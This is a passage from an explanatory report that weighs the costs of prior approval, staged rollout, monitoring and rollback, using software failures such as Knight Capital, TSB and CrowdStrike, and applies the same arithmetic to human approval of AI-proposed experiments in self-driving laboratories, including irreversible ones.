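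Daily caps limit a different part of the risk, which is the number of bad changes a faulty task can make before someone notices. If that takes two days, a cap of 10 allows 20 bad changes and a cap of 2,000 allows 4,000. Meta gives the higher caps to tasks with good safety records, which makes sense for common faults that a record would reveal. But a task with a good record can still have a rare fault, and the higher cap then allows more bad changes before anyone stops the task.

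## Detecting and reversing bad releases

Software teams can limit the harm from each bad change as well as the number of bad changes. They release a change to a few users first, watch for trouble, and restore the old version if they find any. These controls are the main reason a team can use light approval before release, because a mistake the reviewer misses will often do little harm. They work much less well when restoring the old version doesn't undo the harm.

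### One bad release under three controls

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach. The FCA describes one form, the canary deployment, in which the old and new versions run side by side and the new one might get 10% of the traffic at first. The team raises that share as it gains confidence. Monitoring, usually of measurements such as the error rate, helps the team notice a fault sooner. The team can then end the fault by rolling back to the old version, which is usually faster than a repair because nobody has to understand the fault first.

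Suppose an online shop takes 1,000 orders a minute, and a new release makes 5% of them fail. The shop loses $20 on each failed order. Without any controls, the release handles every order from the start. Complaints take 40 minutes to reach an engineer, who needs another 60 minutes to write and release a fix. In those 100 minutes, 5,000 orders fail and the shop loses $100,000.

Suppose the new release handles only 10% of orders for its first hour. Five orders fail each minute, and an automatic alarm sounds after 100 failures, which takes 20 minutes. An engineer needs 30 minutes to confirm the problem and restore the old version, and another 150 orders fail in that time. The total loss is $5,000, or 95% less. The table shows what happens if the shop lacks one of the controls.

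| Controls in place | Failed orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| Staging and rollback, no monitoring | 3,800 | $76,000 |
| Monitoring and rollback, no staging | 1,600 | $32,000 |
| Staging and monitoring, no rollback | 400 | $8,000 |
| All three | 250 | $5,000 |

Monitoring matters most in this example. Without it, the team gives the faulty release to everyone after the first hour, and complaints reach an engineer 40 minutes later. Staging reduces the number of orders that fail in the 30 minutes after the alarm from 1,500 to 150. It doesn't reduce the number that fail before the alarm, which goes off after 100 failures either way.

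A smaller first stage isn't always safer. If the new release handled only 1% of orders, about 30 would fail in the first hour, the alarm wouldn't sound, and the team would go ahead. It would take more than three hours to reach 100 failures. A team that makes its first stage smaller therefore has to make it longer, which brings back some of the delay that light approval was meant to avoid. Staging also does little against faults that appear only under full load or after several months, like the bug in Microsoft's servers.

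### Evidence on how much harm the controls prevent

The 95% saving is an assumption, and little measured evidence exists to replace it. The FCA found that only 14% of the incidents caused by firms' changes affected customers. Firms may have contained most failures early, but many changes are to internal systems that customers never use. People at the FCA's workshops said well-tested rollback plans were important, but the FCA didn't measure what such plans saved.

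The better results of firms with smaller, more frequent releases are slightly more informative, because the FCA's measure of success included the severity and duration of incidents. Good monitoring and rollback would reduce both. But 78% of the firms that released at least weekly had mostly or fully automated their deployments, so automation may explain the better results, rather than staging and rollback.

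Meta uses most of these controls. Abreu and colleagues list peer review, trials by Meta's own staff, automated tests and canary tests before deployment, and engineers watch the logs afterwards. Some changes still cause severe incidents, but we can't tell how much harm the controls prevent unless we know how many faults the canary tests caught or how much worse the incidents would have been otherwise.

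DORA's restore times are similarly limited, because a team that recovers within an hour may have exposed 1% of its users or all of them. To measure the loss avoided, a firm would need to record how many users each bad release reached and for how long, then estimate what the loss would have been if the release had reached everyone and run until a repair was ready.

### When prior approval pays

Prior approval is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

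p·d·(1−r)·L > c + w + (1−p)·f·V

On the left, p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and L is the full loss from a harmful action. The share of that loss which the firm can avoid or recover after release is r, so (1−r)·L is the irreversible loss. On the right, c is the cost of the review and w is the cost of the delay. The last term is the cost of wrongful rejections, where f is the share of good actions the reviewer rejects and V is the value of each. (The letters r and f had other meanings in the earlier formula for a board's approval rate.)

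Suppose 2% of a team's releases are harmful, slightly more than the 1.6% of changes that caused incidents in the FCA's sample. A board stops 30% of the harmful ones and never rejects a good one. The full loss is $100,000, as at the shop, and the team can avoid 95% of it. Each review costs $400, and five days of waiting add $100. The left side is

0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $30

Review therefore saves $30 per release but costs $500. If the team couldn't avoid any of the loss, the same review would save $600, more than it costs. The board would break even if r fell to about 17%, or if r stayed at 95% and the full loss rose to about $1.7 million.

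Rejecting good releases makes board review harder to justify. If the board rejected 9% of good releases and each was worth $1,000, that would add about $88 to the average cost of reviewing a release. Review would then save barely more than it cost, even if there were no way to recover from a bad release.

The same arithmetic supports cheap approval. If a colleague also stops 30% of harmful releases, but the review and the delay together cost only $20, the $30 saving makes the review worthwhile. Good recovery therefore limits how much a team should spend on review before release, but some review can still be worth its cost.

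A risk score can show which changes are worth spending more to review. Abreu and colleagues tested the simpler model that Meta was then using. The 5% of changes it ranked riskiest included 18.7% of those that caused severe incidents. This implies that about 0.63% of the flagged changes caused one, compared with 0.17% of all changes. If a severe incident would cost $1 million, with d and r as before, review would save about $95 per flagged change and $25 per average change. A $50 review would save more than it cost only for the flagged changes.

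The rule can badly understate the value of review if the largest losses are also the hardest to recover. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful releases would each cost $50,000, and the team can recover 96% of that. The hundredth would cost $5.05 million, and the team can't recover any of it. The average loss is still $100,000 and the average r is still about 95%, so the calculation above still gives $30. But the average irreversible loss is now about $52,500 instead of $5,000, so review saves about $315.

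If the team can recognise the releases that could cause the larger loss, it should therefore apply the rule to them separately. If 2% of those releases caused that loss, review would save about $30,000 per release. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory experiment, where r may be close to zero.

### Knight Capital, TSB and CrowdStrike

Rolling back a release restores the earlier software, but it can't recall a payment or make a leaked record private again. Official accounts of three well-known failures show how much can be left to repair after the faulty software has stopped running, or when there is no old version to return to. Each case lacked a different combination of controls.

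| | Prior review | Smaller steps | Staged exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Missing: nobody checked the installation | Partly missing: one release added new code and reused an old switch | Staged installation, but apparently no relevant orders until the last day |
| TSB, 2018 | Extensive, but the board lacked important facts | Mostly missing: most systems moved in one weekend | Missing: the customer base moved together |
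| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Automated, with a faulty check | Present: the update was small | Missing: the update was available to all customers at once |

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight was preparing its order router for a new stock-exchange programme that began on August 1, 2012. From July 27, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

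On August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the switch started Power Peg. This function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted shares and hadn't retested the function. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Fixing the router couldn't undo those trades, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (stocks it had sold without owning them).

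The staged installation gave little protection because the programme hadn't started, so the new code had presumably handled none of its orders before August 1. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the loss built up evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have kept it to about $50 million.

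Rolling back the release made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, but incoming orders still used the switch, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Before the release, the old version had worked only because nothing turned Power Peg on.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Suppose the check cost $100 and would catch half of such mistakes. With an irreversible loss of $460 million at stake, the check would be worth the money if the chance of a mistake this serious were greater than about one in 2.3 million. A board that approved the plan a week earlier probably wouldn't have helped, because the technician made the mistake later. Knight formally reviewed its risk controls, but in those reviews it never considered whether the router itself might malfunction.

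**TSB**, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had a far more formal approval process. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved from its former owner's computer platform to a new one built by SABIS, an IT company in TSB's corporate group. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, the board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready. The board, one of its sub-committees and an executive team then made a series of decisions to start and complete the move.

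All this paperwork didn't reveal an important gap in the testing. The new platform ran on two data centres at once so that one could keep working if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both under load, but in the weeks before the move its IT staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They agreed to this informally and didn't record it or refer it upwards. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the omitted test would probably have found a fault that made internet and mobile banking unavailable for periods after the move. In the rule's terms, TSB's c was high, but d stayed low because the approvers didn't know what to question.

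TSB moved almost everything at once because a staged move between platforms run by different companies would have been difficult and expensive, and because it believed its former owner, Lloyds, was resistant to one. Customers might also have been unable to see all their accounts together during a staged move. TSB transferred some functions earlier, including its mobile app and cash machines, and some of these transfers led to outages and slow recovery. It expected the platform to mature before the main move and didn't properly reconsider whether SABIS was ready.

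Once the data had moved, TSB essentially could not go back to the Lloyds platform. It had prepared only for much smaller problems, and its practice exercises assumed that engineers would fix incidents within a few days. The bank didn't return to normal service until December 10, nearly eight months after the move. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, puts the total cost at £330 million.

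That figure is what TSB lost after its attempts to recover, so it corresponds to the irreversible loss in the rule. If the chance of such a failure had been 10%, and a further review would have stopped it 30% of the time, the review would have been worth almost £10 million. These probabilities are only guesses, but a benefit of that size could easily have justified a delay of several weeks to finish the tests.

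CrowdStrike, a US security company, reversed its faulty update in 78 minutes, but the damage lasted much longer. On July 19, 2024, it sent a small configuration file to its software on customers' Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million systems began restarting repeatedly. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that over 97% of its Windows installations were online five days later and about 99% after ten days. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed.

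According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Windows crashed because the new file required the software to read a twenty-first input when it had only twenty. The automated validator passed the file because it was also written for twenty-one. A person who checked the file against the same definition might well have approved it too.

CrowdStrike also relied on a good record. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for the release: tests from March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier files of this type. There had been only four such files. Even if the new file had been just like them, four successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 53%, with 95% confidence. But the earlier files accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the software never had to read it, and their success provided no evidence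 about this fault.

A staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike already staged its main software releases, starting with its own computers and then early adopters, but it didn't stage these smaller files because it used them to respond quickly to new attacks. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, and engineers had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million.

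Staging a security update can leave customers exposed to an attack while they wait for it. But this file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike has since started deploying these files in stages, waiting at each one to check for problems, and lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

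## What carries over to approving AI-proposed experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots do most of the physical work, and the results feed into the next choice. A software change corresponds most closely to one experiment, such as one mixture of ingredients, and a release to the batch of experiments the robots run together. A batch is often one plate, a plastic tray with 96 or 384 small wells that each hold a separate reaction. Other software terms also have only rough counterparts.

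| Software | Laboratory | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Change | One experiment | A disappointing result can still be useful |
| Release | One plate | A bad well usually leaves its neighbours alone |
| Lead time | Time from proposal to result | The next proposal may depend on the result |
| Standard change | Approved ingredients and methods | Permitted ingredients can still make a bad mixture |
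| Staged rollout | A trial plate before the rest | The trial may take a day |
| Rollback | Often nothing | The materials have already reacted |

### An AI-run campaign of 480 plates

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, shows how much there can be to approve. GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The goal was to make a test protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. Over six months and six rounds, the robots ran 480 plates. Each plate had 384 wells and tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each, alongside controls. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published one.

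The results weren't due to GPT-5 alone. Halfway through, the team improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave the model web access and the paper behind the published recipe. Every author has worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the research.

The paper gives 29,527 different recipes on the 480 plates, but its figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. It also gives totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, as does OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The larger totals may include follow-up tests, though neither account explains the difference.

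Before a plate ran, software checked its layout, controls, number of copies and volumes, and whether each ingredient was available. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed these checks. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions and prepared the ingredients. Smith and colleagues don't mention anyone approving individual plates. People effectively approved limits for the whole campaign and revised them between rounds.

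The team found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates after running them. In one, GPT-5 changed the volume of a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up too full. The team then tightened the software check. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units. Every well received glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to add, so the plate made no protein.

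### Reading 960 experiments a day

Suppose an AI system proposes 960 experiments a day, and a scientist needs five minutes to read each one. That is 80 hours of reading, enough to occupy ten people full time. If the experiments go on 96-well plates, a scientist who approves whole plates makes only ten decisions a day.

Approving plates saves time only if the reviewer doesn't have to read every well. At five minutes per plate, the reviewer spends 50 minutes a day, or about three seconds per experiment. That is long enough to notice missing controls or a strange range of volumes, but not to think about the chemistry of each mixture. The same calculation for the protein campaign follows.

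| Unit of approval | Decisions | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 29,527 | About 2,460 hours |
| Plate | 480 | 40 hours |
| Round | 6 | Half an hour |

Reading every recipe would take one person well over a year. If a laboratory required it, reviewers would probably approve recipes without reading them closely, as happened at the software company where the number of changes tripled and the share with a human comment nearly halved.

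Even plate approval might not have been worthwhile here. A perfect reviewer would have spent 40 hours to save two plates, or 20 hours per plate saved. The contents of a plate cost about $13, based on the total reaction cost of the recipe GPT-5 was trying to beat. Plates, pipette tips and robot time add to that, but they're unlikely to cost as much as 20 hours of a scientist's time. Five minutes of review per plate would be much easier to justify if the plates held scarce patient samples.

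### When each result should shape the next experiment

Waiting for approval can do more damage in a laboratory than in software. A team that finishes ten changes a day and waits a week for approval still releases ten changes a day, just a week late. In a step-by-step search, the system needs the first result before it can choose the second experiment, so the waits add up. If a campaign has R rounds, and each takes time t to run and w to approve, then

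Length of campaign = R × (t + w)

PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory for nanomaterials, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used each result to adjust the next recipe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. That is six minutes per experiment. If a colleague had taken four hours to approve each recipe, about as long as a typical code review at Google, the campaign would have taken more than 20 days. With a weekly board approving each recipe, it would have taken over two years. If the board had approved the whole campaign at once, it would have waited an average of 3.5 days to start.

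The protein campaign had only six rounds over six months, so a weekly board would have added about 21 days. That delay would have been a nuisance, but it wouldn't have changed what the campaign could achieve.

A laboratory can also reduce the waiting by running fewer, larger rounds. However, the system then chooses several experiments without knowing how the others in the batch will turn out, so some may be redundant. Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, measured how batching affected one search method on 19 test problems. Their score adds up, over the whole search, the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one. Compared with running one experiment at a time, the median score was 9% worse with batches of up to 2 experiments, 10% worse with up to 4, 25% worse with up to 8 and 34% worse with up to 16.

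Other studies have found smaller losses from batching. In simulations of laser pulses, *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) found that batches of 1, 4 and 8 gave similar results for a similar number of runs. A search for proteins in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) needed slightly more tests when it used batches of up to 16, but fewer rounds. Small batches therefore seem to require few extra experiments. If PoLARIS had run its 120 experiments in batches of 4, four-hour approvals would have added 5 days instead of 20.

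Preparing an experiment can take longer than approving it. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into steps a robot can follow, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. A few days' wait for approval matters less there, especially if approval can happen during the preparation. AutoLabs, the laboratory's AI tool, does this work much faster, so approval would make up a larger share of the delay.

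### Plates impose their own batches

A laboratory that uses multi-well plates has to bundle experiments even if approval takes no time or effort, because the robots fill, seal, incubate and measure all the wells together. Approving wells separately wouldn't let any of them start sooner. If one reviewer spent five minutes on each well of a 96-well plate, the first well approved would wait almost eight hours for the last approval.

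The usual arguments against large releases are also weaker for plates. A bad recipe normally spoils only its own wells, so the laboratory can still use the other results. Faults are also easier to trace, because each well is measured separately, with controls beside it. The software evidence for small releases therefore gives a laboratory little reason to run half-empty plates.

### Negative results, wasted runs and harmful runs

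Change fail rate has no direct counterpart in a laboratory because a failed experiment can be just what the scientists needed to know. It helps to separate three outcomes:

- A negative result is a valid measurement that counts against the hypothesis or shows that a recipe works badly.
- A wasted run produces no usable data.
- A harmful run injures someone, damages equipment or destroys something valuable.

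An AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden predicted that adding the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar. The Russian news article *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) reports that the lysine protected the cells instead. The experiment still revealed something about yeast, and the system could use its unsuccessful experiments to plan the next ones.

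A chemistry campaign in Toronto shows how misleading a simple fail rate would be. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to measure a plate of 28 wells, where people had already prepared the reactions, and find the best way to make a dye. Of the 24 wells that tested different oxidants, 21 gave usable measurements of the product, and 17 of those contained less than a tenth as much dye as the best well. Counting those 17 as failures would give the campaign a fail rate of 81%, even though it found its answer and the agent needed the poor results to rank the oxidants.

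An approver who wanted a low fail rate could achieve it by choosing experiments with obvious outcomes. For an experiment that succeeds with probability p, the expected information in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An experiment with an even chance of success yields one bit of information on average, while one with a 99% chance yields about 0.08 bits. This measure ignores that some answers are more useful than others, but it shows why an approver shouldn't reject an experiment just because it will probably fail.

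The share of wasted runs is the nearest substitute for change fail rate. In Toronto, two of the 28 wells never gave usable data, apparently because the sample transfer failed. Approval can prevent design faults but not execution faults like this one, so a laboratory should also record which kind each fault was. It should count harmful runs separately, because one may matter more than many wasted runs.

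### When every well has the same fault

The fail-rate arithmetic for software assumed that changes fail independently. That is a poor assumption for a plate designed by one model, because a single mistaken premise or line of code can affect every well, as the unit-conversion error did.

Suppose each well on a 96-well plate has a 2% chance of a design fault. If the faults are independent, about 14% of plates (0.98^96) will have no faults. If the faults always come from one mistake shared by the whole plate, 98% of plates will have no faults and 2% will have a fault in every well.

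| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average faulty wells per plate | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Plates with no faults | 14% | 98% |
| Plates with every well faulty | Practically none | 2% |
| Faulty wells a reviewer finds by checking one well per plate | About 1% | All, if the reviewer recognises the fault |

Plate approval is much more useful when the wells share a fault, because a reviewer can find it by reading just one of them. Any well of the glucose-and-ribose plate would have shown a recipe with two ingredients instead of a dozen or so. But if the reviewer doesn't recognise the fault in the first well, reading the rest probably won't help, because the same mistake will look equally reasonable in each. Missing it can lose the whole plate, or all 960 experiments if the mistake runs through all ten plates in a day's work.

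Real plates contain both kinds of fault. A reviewer could look closely at a few wells for shared mistakes, while the software checks every well for faults it can recognise, such as a volume outside the permitted range.

A laboratory might have a second AI model read proposals carefully, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

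Legal questions with a few fixed answers probably exaggerate how often models share mistakes, since there are many more ways to design a bad experiment. Even so, a moderate overlap would matter. Suppose 2% of plates have a fault and a second model misses a tenth of faults when it judges independently. The faulty plates it let through would be 0.2% of all plates. If it shared the first model's mistake half the time and judged independently otherwise, they would be 1.1%, more than five times as many.

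### What can stand in for peers and tests

**Bench scientists** are the closest equivalent to software peers, but much of what they notice isn't in a written proposal. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a chemist who recognises the signs of a reaction about to run out of control and a biologist who notices contamination. Both are watching the experiment. Scientists who move from the bench to an approval queue can still object to a bad plan, but they will miss these signs.

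There is little evidence on how well anyone can judge AI-designed experiments in advance. In the first three rounds of the protein campaign, a second language model acting as principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) scored the designs. Smith and colleagues found that the best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and that costs also fell in later rounds without scoring. This is a weak test because the team changed the ingredients and the model's tools between rounds. It also covers only predictions of which designs would do well, and a reviewer who can't predict that may still recognise a design that is pointless or dangerous.

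**Protocol validation** resembles automated testing and looks the most useful of these substitutes for preventing wasted runs. Like a test, it catches only the faults someone has written a rule for. The Ginkgo checks missed the altered buffer volume until the team added a rule. PNNL's AutoLabs instead gives the planned steps back to a language model to check, sometimes with a list of things to verify. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the list made procedures more correct, while checks without one were better at finding wrong chemical amounts but also added needless steps, such as extra water. The researchers tested five experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two, and they still want a person to review each plan before it runs.

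**Simulation** can catch problems that depend on the equipment. The VERID system, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), uses a digital copy of the laboratory to block movements that would cause a collision and mixtures that its rules mark as hazardous. This covers known hazards, but a new reaction may be worth running because nobody can simulate it.

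**Trial runs** work like a staged rollout. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one mistake affects all ten plates in a round. Without a trial, the laboratory loses an average of 0.2 plates per round. If it runs one plate first and stops when that fails, it loses an average of 0.02. But the protein reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, so the trial would add about a day to each round to save an average of 0.18 plates. That delay isn't worthwhile for cheap plates, but it would make more sense for expensive materials. A trial would also make more sense if it could reveal the fault within minutes.

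### Approving ingredients and limits in advance

Class approval carries over well when software can check the limits. During the protein campaign, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients. People bought the ones they could find and added them to the permitted list, and GPT-5 could then use them without further approval. This is similar to a standard change, except that the recipes differ from one another, which makes them more like Meta's AI-written transformations than its fixed ones. Each recipe therefore still needs its own check.

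Ingredients that are safe on their own can be dangerous when mixed. Household bleach and acid are both ordinary laboratory supplies, but together they release chlorine gas. A check on availability and volume would pass both. The approver also has to consider combinations, and a list of 40 ingredients has 780 possible pairs, even before accounting for amounts or heat.

A clean record gives limited reassurance here too. If 480 plates had run without harm, the true rate of harmful plates could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The 29,527 recipes don't provide much stronger evidence, because recipes from one model on the same plate aren't independent trials.

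### Single, batch or campaign approval

Single approval makes most sense when experiments are slow, expensive or unlike one another. Five minutes of review adds almost no time to an experiment that lasts a week, and a person can object to something no rule anticipated. A laboratory can also require single approval only for certain actions. *PUDA* (2026), a paper on software for controlling laboratory equipment, suggests that an AI agent could wait for human approval before it heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up a sample, while routine commands go through automatic checks. But at 960 experiments a day, single approval would either stop the work or become a formality.

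Batch approval suits 96-well plates because the reviewer can see the complete list of mixtures before anything runs. Comparing wells may reveal a missing control or a shared error that would be hard to see in one recipe. The decision also comes when the laboratory has to pause anyway, between rounds of results. At 15 minutes per plate, a reviewer could check ten plates a day in two and a half hours. The main weakness is that the reviewer can miss one dangerous mixture among 96, so software should flag the unusual ones.

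Campaign approval is the only one of the three that can keep up with a search like PoLARIS's. It also lets people concentrate on the goal and the limits, while software enforces those limits on every run. In Toronto, a researcher approved the agent's goal, the wells it could measure, the method and the number of measurements. The agent's longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool requests, including one to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on that permission.

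In the Toronto campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30 about 20 minutes after the approval. The system had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the record without approval. The agent used only 20 measurements in the end, but a campaign approval isn't worth much if people can change its terms this easily, even for good reasons.

The limit may affect how an AI system searches. When Liu and colleagues replayed the saved measurements with Claude Opus 5, the agent usually found the best well at around its seventh measurement. In the one replay where it could measure all 28 wells, it went through them in order and reached the best one on the 21st. An approver who sets a generous limit could therefore slow the search, though one replay is very little evidence.

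These results come from a low-risk task in which the agent only measured reactions that people had already prepared. The software checks covered instrument use, not chemical hazards, and nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. A laboratory that let an agent mix new chemicals would need stricter limits and better evidence that those limits work.

A monitoring system could bring people back into decisions when a campaign goes badly. UChicago News' *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes software that tracks a campaign's progress and prompts scientists to decide whether to change strategy when performance declines. This could prevent many wasted runs, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a hazard, because an experiment can become more dangerous while its results improve.

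None of these studies compares single, batch and campaign approval with the same AI system, laboratory and reviewers. They also don't measure what share of faulty proposals a human reviewer catches, which matters most in deciding whether review is worthwhile. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which proposes a framework for controlling and recording AI-proposed experiments, still treats improvements in throughput and fault recovery as hypotheses to test. A laboratory could begin to fill the gap without running any experiments, by planting known faults in a set of proposals and recording which ones reviewers notice when they see the proposals one at a time, grouped into plates, and as campaign limits.

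## Experiments that cannot be undone

When GPT-5's unit-conversion error ruined a plate in the protein campaign, the laboratory lost cheap ingredients and about a day, and it could run the plate again. Other experiments destroy something nobody can replace. Detecting a mistake quickly then does little good, so preventing it matters much more. This strengthens the case for checking experiments before they run, but the question of who should check them remains open.

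### Permanent losses in a laboratory

The simplest permanent loss is a sample that nobody can collect again, such as the last millilitre of blood from a patient who has since died. If a robot adds the wrong reagent to it, the laboratory loses this measurement and any later ones it might have made with better equipment. A broken instrument is usually less serious because the laboratory can buy another. If insurance pays to replace a detector destroyed in a collision, the laboratory loses only the time it waits for delivery.

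Contaminating a shared stock can do more harm than breaking an instrument, because people may keep using it without noticing. HeLa, a fast-growing line of human cancer cells, has overgrown many other cell lines, and some researchers have published results on cells they had misidentified. A laboratory that kept a clean frozen copy can restore its stock, but it can't easily correct other people's work.

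Experiments on animals often kill them by design. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that research and testing in the EU used 8 million animals in 2020. Whoever approves such an experiment accepts the deaths in advance for what it might reveal. A valid result may justify them even if it is negative, but a wasted run doesn't. If the unit-conversion error had affected the dose for a group of mice, the laboratory would have needed a second group to get its answer.

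Experiments can also injure or kill people. Compensation can pay for care and lost income, but it can't reverse a death. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) mentions the death of Jesse Gelsinger, who was receiving an experimental gene treatment, and the harm to six volunteers who tested the drug TGN1412.

If an organism escapes, the harm can keep growing after the experiment stops, because the organism reproduces. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. A toxin doesn't multiply, but it may reach people before anyone can clean it up.

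### The approval rule when nothing is recoverable

Under the earlier rule for when prior approval is worth its cost, a $500 board review of a software release saved only $30, because the team could avoid or recover 95% of the $100,000 loss.

Now suppose a mistake in an experiment would destroy a sample worth $100,000. As before, the chance of a mistake is 2% and the board would stop 30% of mistakes, but r, the recoverable share of the loss, is now zero. The saving is

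0.02 × 0.3 × 1 × $100,000 = $600

Review now saves $100 more than it costs. The chance of a mistake, the reviewer and the price are the same as before, so review has become worthwhile only because the experiment cannot be undone. The saving is proportional to 1 − r, which rises from 0.05 to 1, so review saves 20 times as much.

A better reviewer couldn't have made the same difference, because even a perfect one would save only $100 per release when 95% of the loss is recoverable. If none of the loss is recoverable, the review breaks even once the reviewer stops 25% of harmful experiments.

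Irreversibility alone doesn't justify review. The contents of a ruined plate in the protein campaign couldn't be recovered either, but they cost only about $13, so the same reviewer would save about eight cents per plate on average. The $100 margin in the example is also small. If the chance of a mistake were 1% instead of 2%, review would save only $300, less than the $500 it costs.

The rule also requires putting a monetary value on the harm, which is hard when the harm is a death. Suppose a laboratory values preventing a death at $10 million, and an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of killing someone. The board would then save $300 per experiment on average, which is less than it costs. A colleague who stopped the same share of dangerous experiments for $20 per experiment would easily be worth the money. Managers who refuse to trade deaths for money need to set a fixed limit on the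 risk, and can then use the arithmetic to find the cheapest way to stay under it.

### When delay destroys the sample

Waiting for approval can cause a permanent loss. Suppose tissue from an operation is usable for six hours and is worth $5,000 to researchers. There is a 2% chance that a flawed protocol will waste it, and a board would stop 30% of flawed protocols. Review would therefore prevent $30 of expected loss, but the $5,000 sample would decay before the board met. A technician who spent ten minutes checking the protocol could prevent the same expected loss while the tissue was still usable.

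The delay can be much longer when many committees have to agree. Rice cites a study of cancer care at 65 institutions. Review boards at Harvard, Rand and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the study, but the boards at 20 of the institutions still required changes to the protocol, which caused delays of more than a year. Some patients may well have died before anyone could collect data from them. Rice, a doctor who found these boards frustrating, chose his examples to criticise them, but he also accepts that human trials need close oversight.

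A laboratory can avoid some of these losses by approving the work before the sample exists. If surgeons have scheduled an operation for Thursday, a reviewer can approve the protocol the week before. The laboratory can also make samples last longer. Early in his career, Rice worked in the laboratory that developed a widely used solution for preserving donor organs. Preservation gives people more time to decide, but only for samples that survive it.

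### Option value

Delaying a permanent decision can do more good than harm if it brings new information first. Economists call this benefit option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. The standard example is a piece of wild land that nobody can restore once the owner builds on it. An owner who waits can still build later.

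Suppose a laboratory has enough of a rare sample for one test. The existing test would produce a result worth $6,000 now or $5,500 in a month. By then, the laboratory will know whether a new method works. The new method has a 25% chance of working, and if it does, its result would be worth $20,000.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Use the existing test now | $6,000 |
| Commit now to the new method | $5,000 |
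| Wait a month, then use the existing test whatever happens | $5,500 |
| Wait a month, then choose the better test | $9,125 |

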